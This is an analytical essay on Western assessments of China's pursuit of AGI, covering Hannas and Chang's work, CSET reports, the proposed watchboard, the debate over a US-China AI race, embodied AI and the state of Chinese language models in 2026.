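The 2022 report already contained evidence for both sides. In a July 2021 news release, Tencent's AI laboratory put "AGI" in brackets after the phrase. But Zeng Yi, a prominent advocate of AI safety in Beijing, wrote only that "a certain general ability" might help a system cope with unexpected situations, a much more modest aim than matching people.

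When the Chinese state adopted AGI as a goal depends on how the phrase is translated. Hannas and colleagues find the phrase in the 2017 plan. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that the plan rarely mentions general systems, and dates the change to April 2023, when an official account of a Politburo meeting first promoted them. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the March 2026 plan the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI. Beijing has been pursuing AGI since 2017 if the phrase meant human-level AI all along, but may have started only recently if it meant versatile software. In the second case, the 2017 plan gives less support to the fear of a self-reinforcing lead.

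Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offers the most convincing answer, because it rests on how the documents use the phrase. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Qian accepts "general-purpose AI" as a safe reading for 2017. The 2026 plan, however, lists 通用人工智能 separately from "general-purpose large models", so there it must mean something more. Even so, the plan's only commitment is to "explore" ways of developing it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, by AI Safety in China, takes that wording to imply neither a near-term timetable nor confidence in any one approach, and warns that the Chinese term need not carry all the connotations of the English one. Wang's intended meaning when coining the term doesn't establish what the State Council's drafters meant by it in 2017. "The same endgame" fairly describes what many Chinese scientists and companies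 want, but it goes too far as a description of the state's aims in 2017.

### The watchboard

Chapter 15 presents the editors' proposed remedy for this uncertainty, a "watchboard" that would track selected signs of Chinese AI progress in open sources. Hannas and colleagues give ten reasons for building one. Several concern threats, but they also argue that good data would keep the United States from overreacting, as it did around 1960 to a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. They add the practical reason that Chinese topics attract funding.

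The watchboard starts from the database of organisations and people that the editors had already begun to build. Analysts record each entity, its attributes and its connections, merge different spellings of the same name, and remove errors. They then periodically search the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and the internet for 100 to 200 Chinese and English keywords. Matches produce alerts, and people decide which ones matter. The authors planned to survey AI experts from time to time so the system could give more weight to the most informative terms.

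Two further lists contain signs for analysts to watch for. One covers general signs, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, movements of known scientists and purchases of computing power. The other covers lines of research, from brain implants to whole-brain emulation. Many of these signs are ambiguous. For example, both lists include work on AI safety, presumably because people who expect powerful systems worry about controlling them, but more safety work could also mean only that a laboratory has become more careful.

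The keyword list, which the authors call a first attempt, also contains mistakes. It translates "architecture search", the automated design of neural networks, with 建筑, the word for buildings. It includes the "relative strength index (RSI)", a stock-trading indicator, probably because it shares its initials with recursive self-improvement. These errors are easy to correct. A harder problem is that developers may not use the expected words at all. Qian describes a system from the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, that fed records of its own work back into training and found more than 100 new network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, though both seemed to be attempting it. Qian concludes that the use of such terms in plans and speeches is a poor guide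 to how hard China is pursuing the technology.

The early searches tested only whether the method could find activity. They rediscovered Xiamen but missed Wuhan, which was later the subject of a whole report, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025). Judging progress is harder. Hannas and colleagues write that a true watchboard needs a defined end point, but that experts do not agree on what general AI is or how to tell that it is getting closer. The researchers hoped to add numerical benchmarks later.

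Outsiders can now fill some of this gap by directly testing the abilities of the many models that Chinese companies publish. But they can test a model only once it exists and is available. Open sources may give earlier warning, and they are more useful for projects with no product to test, such as brain atlases and implants.

The editors recommended a watchboard with a team of eleven, most of them skilled readers of Chinese, and offered to give their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to run it. Officials agreed in principle that such a system was needed, but in the editors' view no intelligence agency was suited to run it and nobody wanted to pay for a new body. A team of that size would cost very little by the standards of national security, and even an imperfect watchboard might have detected what was happening in Wuhan.

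### Chinese views on safety

Chapter 14, by Helen Toner, covers AI safeguards inside and outside China. The editors' companion works provide some evidence of what Chinese scientists think. In the 2020 survey, 96% of respondents agreed that next-generation AI needs international structures and agreements to keep it safe. But most described concern about AI safety in China as moderate, and a third of the specialists said there was none. Hannas and colleagues thought this support for agreements deserved a serious response from other governments, but were less sure that China's political leaders shared it.

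Some influential Chinese scientists welcome machines more intelligent than people. Huang Tiejun, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in 2019 that superintelligence would come sooner or later, "so why wait?" Zeng Yi, whose group drew up ethical principles for AI, favours general AI partly for safety reasons, because narrow systems also fail when they meet something unexpected. Hannas and colleagues suggest that China's scientists might get ahead by ignoring safety concerns that slow other countries down. They give no example of a Chinese AI laboratory doing so, and part of their evidence is China's handling of COVID-19.

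Official statements have since given risk more attention. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute, Xi called for better laws and a system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Toner, commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, was struck by how little the Party's message had changed. The official account of the session mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, so it is unclear which dangers the leaders had in mind. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2025. Its Chinese title, like much official writing on the subject, uses the word 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". A call for more 安全 may refer to hackers, political control or AI that nobody can control, so readers have to check the measures themselves to find out which.

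## Western assessments of China's pursuit of AGI since 2022

In October 2022, ten weeks after Hannas and Chang's book appeared, the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both events bear on the book's claim that China was trying several routes to AGI. The chip controls made it harder for China to pursue LLMs, the route that needs the most computing power, while ChatGPT persuaded most American companies and investors that this was the route worth funding. Western analysts have since disagreed about whether China's other routes are a serious attempt to reach AGI, and about how much its leaders care about reaching it.

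### The editors' reports, 2023 to 2025

The editors returned to the subject in CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), written with the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou. They wanted to know whether Chinese scientists who talked about AGI were also doing research towards it. They listed a dozen relevant topics, including memory, common-sense reasoning and learning from very few examples, and searched for papers on them by Chinese scientists from 2018 to 2022. After discarding thousands of routine studies on subjects such as driverless cars and facial recognition, they had 850 papers left.

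They concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. The papers show capable scientists working on every topic on the list. Of these papers, 61 discussed AGI in general, but the rest dealt with component problems that many researchers study without aiming for AGI. Because the team removed the ordinary work, the collection can't show how much of Chinese AI research is directed at AGI, and Hannas and colleagues say it was never meant to represent the whole field. CSET's one-page *Summary* describes China's movement towards broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy", a bolder claim that a count of papers can't establish.

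The study credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the total. This share is too high because the team added up the institutions' separate counts, so a paper by authors at two of them was counted twice. Adding up the counts for all 370 Chinese institutions in the same way would give about 1,440 papers, far more than the actual 850. Beijing is still clearly the centre, since the four most prolific institutions are all there.

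Only 66 of the papers have authors with American affiliations, and the team judged that foreign contributions supported the research without driving it. This is somewhat at odds with the book's heavy emphasis on foreign technology. However, a count of affiliations doesn't include what scientists learned while studying abroad, and most scientists active in this field have worked or will work outside China.

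In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues examined what Chinese scientists thought of LLMs. They quote leading figures who doubt that such models can achieve general intelligence just by getting larger. Song-Chun Zhu, who founded the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares the achievements of China's LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. Tang Jie, the founder of the LLM company Zhipu, expects larger models to keep improving but thinks human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world". The team reviewed 63 papers on AGI and LLMs and highlighted 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses, such as false statements and poor reasoning.

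The report mainly warns that American developers have created a "monoculture" and will have little to fall back on if progress in LLMs stalls. China's more varied research could then give it the lead, much as early state investment helped it dominate the solar panel market. Hannas and colleagues also suggest a political motive for China's approach. LLMs are hard to censor, whereas Zhu promises an AI that acts on built-in values, which the Party could presumably choose.

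The evidence is weaker than the warning suggests. A search for papers about the defects of LLMs can't show how many Chinese researchers are satisfied with them. Several of the 24 papers propose better ways to adapt or prompt the models, which is still work on the LLM approach. Zhu also has an institute to promote, and the title of a speech that month, translated by CSET as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the race as above all "a struggle to control the narrative". Still, Zhu is far from alone. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a former president of China's main computing society, complaining that people exaggerate isolated successes in AI.

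The May 2025 report is about Wuhan, which the editors had once overlooked. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei were supplying AI to local industry there, while a Peking University institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, was building a "large-scale social simulator". A BIGAI scientist described the simulator as a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could test the long-term effects of their decisions. Hannas and colleagues expect the AI to learn from the people it helps to govern and to become more general as it does. They see Wuhan as the pilot for a national system.

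The infrastructure is well documented. The city's AI computing centre quadrupled its capacity between 2021 and 2024 and was reportedly serving 300 companies. But the evidence that this work is leading to AGI comes from the developers' own descriptions, and the evidence of a national rollout includes a slogan from an institute's website. A simulator could help officials manage a city or control its people without being a step towards AGI.

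*China's Embodied AI*, published in December 2025, presents the strongest evidence of state backing. In theory, an embodied AI that learns by acting in the world never runs out of data, can correct its mistakes from the results of its actions, and can share what it learns with other machines. Hannas and colleagues list seventeen official plans and other events between May 2023 and October 2025. The premier's annual report to the legislature included embodied AI for the first time in March 2025, and the Party's Central Committee called for its faster development in October. A grading guide from China's National Library of Standards defines AGI as the fifth and last stage of embodied intelligence.

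Research on embodied AI was growing from a low base. Tsinghua University, the most prolific institution, produced 43 papers in almost four years. The team concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the work may just produce better robots.

### The argument for a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to the 2017 plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The editors' later reports offer a more detailed case, which runs roughly as follows:

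1. China's leading AI scientists and institutes say that they want to build AGI.
2. State plans endorse their work, and public money supports it.
3. The research is real and follows several routes.
4. So the Chinese state is pursuing AGI.

In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues add that China and the United States are in a race. They see the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that openly aims at AGI, as confirmation of this.

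Scientists and companies have financial and political reasons to talk about AGI. Qian notes that the head of the AI company Z.ai did so shortly before the company sold shares to the public. But Qian also describes state-backed laboratories presenting AGI research as part of AI+, the government's programme for putting AI to practical use. The laboratories would not need to do this if AGI were what officials wanted to hear about, which suggests that some scientists want AGI more than the officials who fund them do.

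The editors' best reply to the charge that Chinese statements about AGI are empty talk is that the organisations making them also publish relevant research. Of 20 organisations that the editors had identified from public statements as having an AGI focus, 17 appeared in the 2023 collection, with an average of 25 papers each, compared with about four for all Chinese institutions. Large, well-known institutions would publish more on almost any topic, so the comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but it does show that research accompanied the statements.

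Official priorities are a more serious objection to the claim that China is racing toward AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) describes Chinese policymakers as far more concerned with spreading AI through the economy soon than with AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race a "misleading narrative". Qian points out that the executive summary of the 2026 Five-Year Plan doesn't mention AGI, and that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to focus on practical problems.

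Hannas and Chang think that a country doesn't have to choose between applying AI and pursuing AGI. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, praised China for applying AI while American companies chased AGI, CSET replied that China was doing both. On this view, embodied AI serves both aims, because a robot in a factory earns money while it gathers the experience that a more general AI would need. Many Chinese scientists evidently believe this, but the government doesn't necessarily agree. It would open many of the same research centres if it wanted robots only to replace a shrinking workforce.

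The reports of 2023 to 2025 also give no total for state spending on AGI, so it is hard to tell whether AGI is a national priority or just one of the many things that China funds. Hannas and colleagues answer that national programmes in China typically begin as local pilots. That is a good reason to watch Wuhan, but most pilots in any country stay small, and this pattern is little evidence of China's current priorities.

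Matthew Johnson is more certain than the editors. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners that would narrow the gap with American firms and tie the resulting models to Party rule. The science ministry and the Beijing city government both back BIGAI, which is good evidence that the state supports such work. But five months later the new Five-Year Plan contained only a promise to "explore" paths to AGI, which is weaker wording than one would expect for a top priority.

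The evidence is good enough to conclude that the Chinese state knowingly funds people who are trying to build AGI. To be in a race, the state would also have to be trying to build it before the United States and be willing to give up other things to do so. In January 2025, Hannas and Chang called it "dangerously misleading" to assume that both countries were competing in the same arena, and in December they criticised American advocates of a race for equating victory with ever larger models.

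### Washington's Manhattan Project

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, first recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and the defence secretary would give the supplies they need the highest priority rating.

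The Commission's own findings are more measured. It reported that China was having "mixed success" in AI, that the United States led in models and total computing power, and that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. The Commission cites no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, from Hannas and Chang or anyone else, in either its findings or its recommendation. The chapter is indirectly linked to their book. It draws on a hearing in February 2024, the month when Luong (2024), co-author of the book's opening chapter, testified to the Commission. It also cites a briefing on Chinese industrial policy by Karen Sutter, another contributor. But these links don't show that the editors' work inspired the recommendation.

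*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay by a freelance journalist published the same day in The Obsolete Newsletter, mainly criticizes the missing evidence. The journalist found only a handful of references to AGI in the Commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States build it, yet one commissioner had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist also noted that the Commission defined AGI in one sentence as both equal to people and better than the best of them. The essay compares the affair to the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead that the editors cite when they argue for better monitoring.

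A reader, Seth, objected that slips of this kind matter little if AGI would be as important as the Commission thinks, and that a plan from 2017 is no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. The second point is fair, but if nobody outside knows what the leaders want, neither does the Commission, which was proposing a crash programme. Seth also suspected that an American race to AGI might start a Chinese one, a possibility the proposal should at least have considered.

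By August 2026 the debate in Washington had become more careful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. It describes China's approach as a messy and developing mix, which fits the documents better than the view that China is secretly racing to AGI or the view that it is completely indifferent.

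CNAS also doubts that whoever builds AGI first will automatically dominate. A country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. The same doubt applies to the self-reinforcing lead that the editors read into the 2017 plan. Even so, CNAS wants Washington to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, so it evidently takes the possibility seriously.

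### Robots, chips and self-improvement

Qian's essay, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in 2026, is the most useful account of how Chinese researchers think AGI might arrive. Many people in American laboratories expect AI to write successively better AI. In the Chinese version, AI improves by acting in the physical world. Developers first build a model that can handle images and sound as well as text, and that can predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. They then put it in a robot, whose successes and failures become new training data, and the improved model goes back into the robot.

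This loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software, and Qian stresses that Chinese developers have not settled on it. DeepSeek, for example, shows no clear interest in robots. But the idea has reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested but not yet convinced.

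Qian suggests that the chip shortage helps explain the idea's appeal. Chinese companies can't easily win a contest of computing power, so they have reason to prefer a theory in which factories and robots matter more. The theory could still be sincere and correct. American laboratories, which have plenty of chips, likewise favour a theory that suits their resources.

MERICS treats embodied AI mainly as industrial policy. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026) lists growth and economic and military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers see in it, and AGI only as a possible one. Over the past five years China has installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, but most are fixed machines that do a single job, so they gather little of the varied experience that could, in theory, lead to AGI. China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, some 90% of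 the world's total, but the founder of one leading maker says those in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. The robots shown dancing and kickboxing in company videos are usually preprogrammed or controlled by a human operator.

Chang and colleagues also found that Chinese makers of humanoids depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, and still look to American research for advances in the robots' "brains". The chip controls therefore still affect embodied AI, even if it needs less computing power than the largest LLMs. China's robots are currently better evidence of manufacturing strength than of progress towards AGI.

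### Language models in December 2026

Nearly two years after the editors warned of a monoculture, the strongest public models were American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the American models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Both groups were developed from LLMs.

This counts against the harsher criticisms in the January 2025 report. Hannas and colleagues wrote that LLMs had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that there was "no theoretical basis" for hoping reasoning would emerge. They accepted that newer techniques had improved the models' reasoning, but compared such fixes to a game of whack-a-mole. Developers in both countries still kept building on LLMs, and got their strongest models that way.

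Their success also casts doubt on the idea that China's advantage lies in other routes to AGI. Chinese companies came within months of the leaders using LLMs, the approach Chinese scientists had criticised, despite the chip controls and with an unknown amount of help from distillation. Neither brain-inspired nor embodied AI has yet produced a general-purpose model to rival theirs. Chang told Kuo (2024), in *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*, that Chinese leadership in AI by 2030 was "plausible, even probable". "Plausible" still looks right, but if it happens, LLMs and their successors are the most likely reason.

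The milder critics have been more accurate. Tang and several others said only that LLMs would not be enough by themselves, and developers have since added images, sound, outside tools and much more training by trial and error. It is still unclear whether these additions will be enough for AGI, especially in the physical world, where robots are still clumsy. Even success with robots might not settle the argument, because Pu Muming, one of China's leading neuroscientists, expects an LLM to serve as the robot's brain. If such a machine became generally capable, both sides could claim to have been right.

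The value of a lead of a few months depends on what drives progress next. If American models soon speed up their own development, as many people in the laboratories expect, the gap could widen quickly, and China's slower approach of improving AI through use in the physical world would come too late. If progress instead comes to depend on experience in factories and streets, China has more places to gather it. Rankings of public models can't show which is happening, because the first signs would probably appear in unreleased systems.
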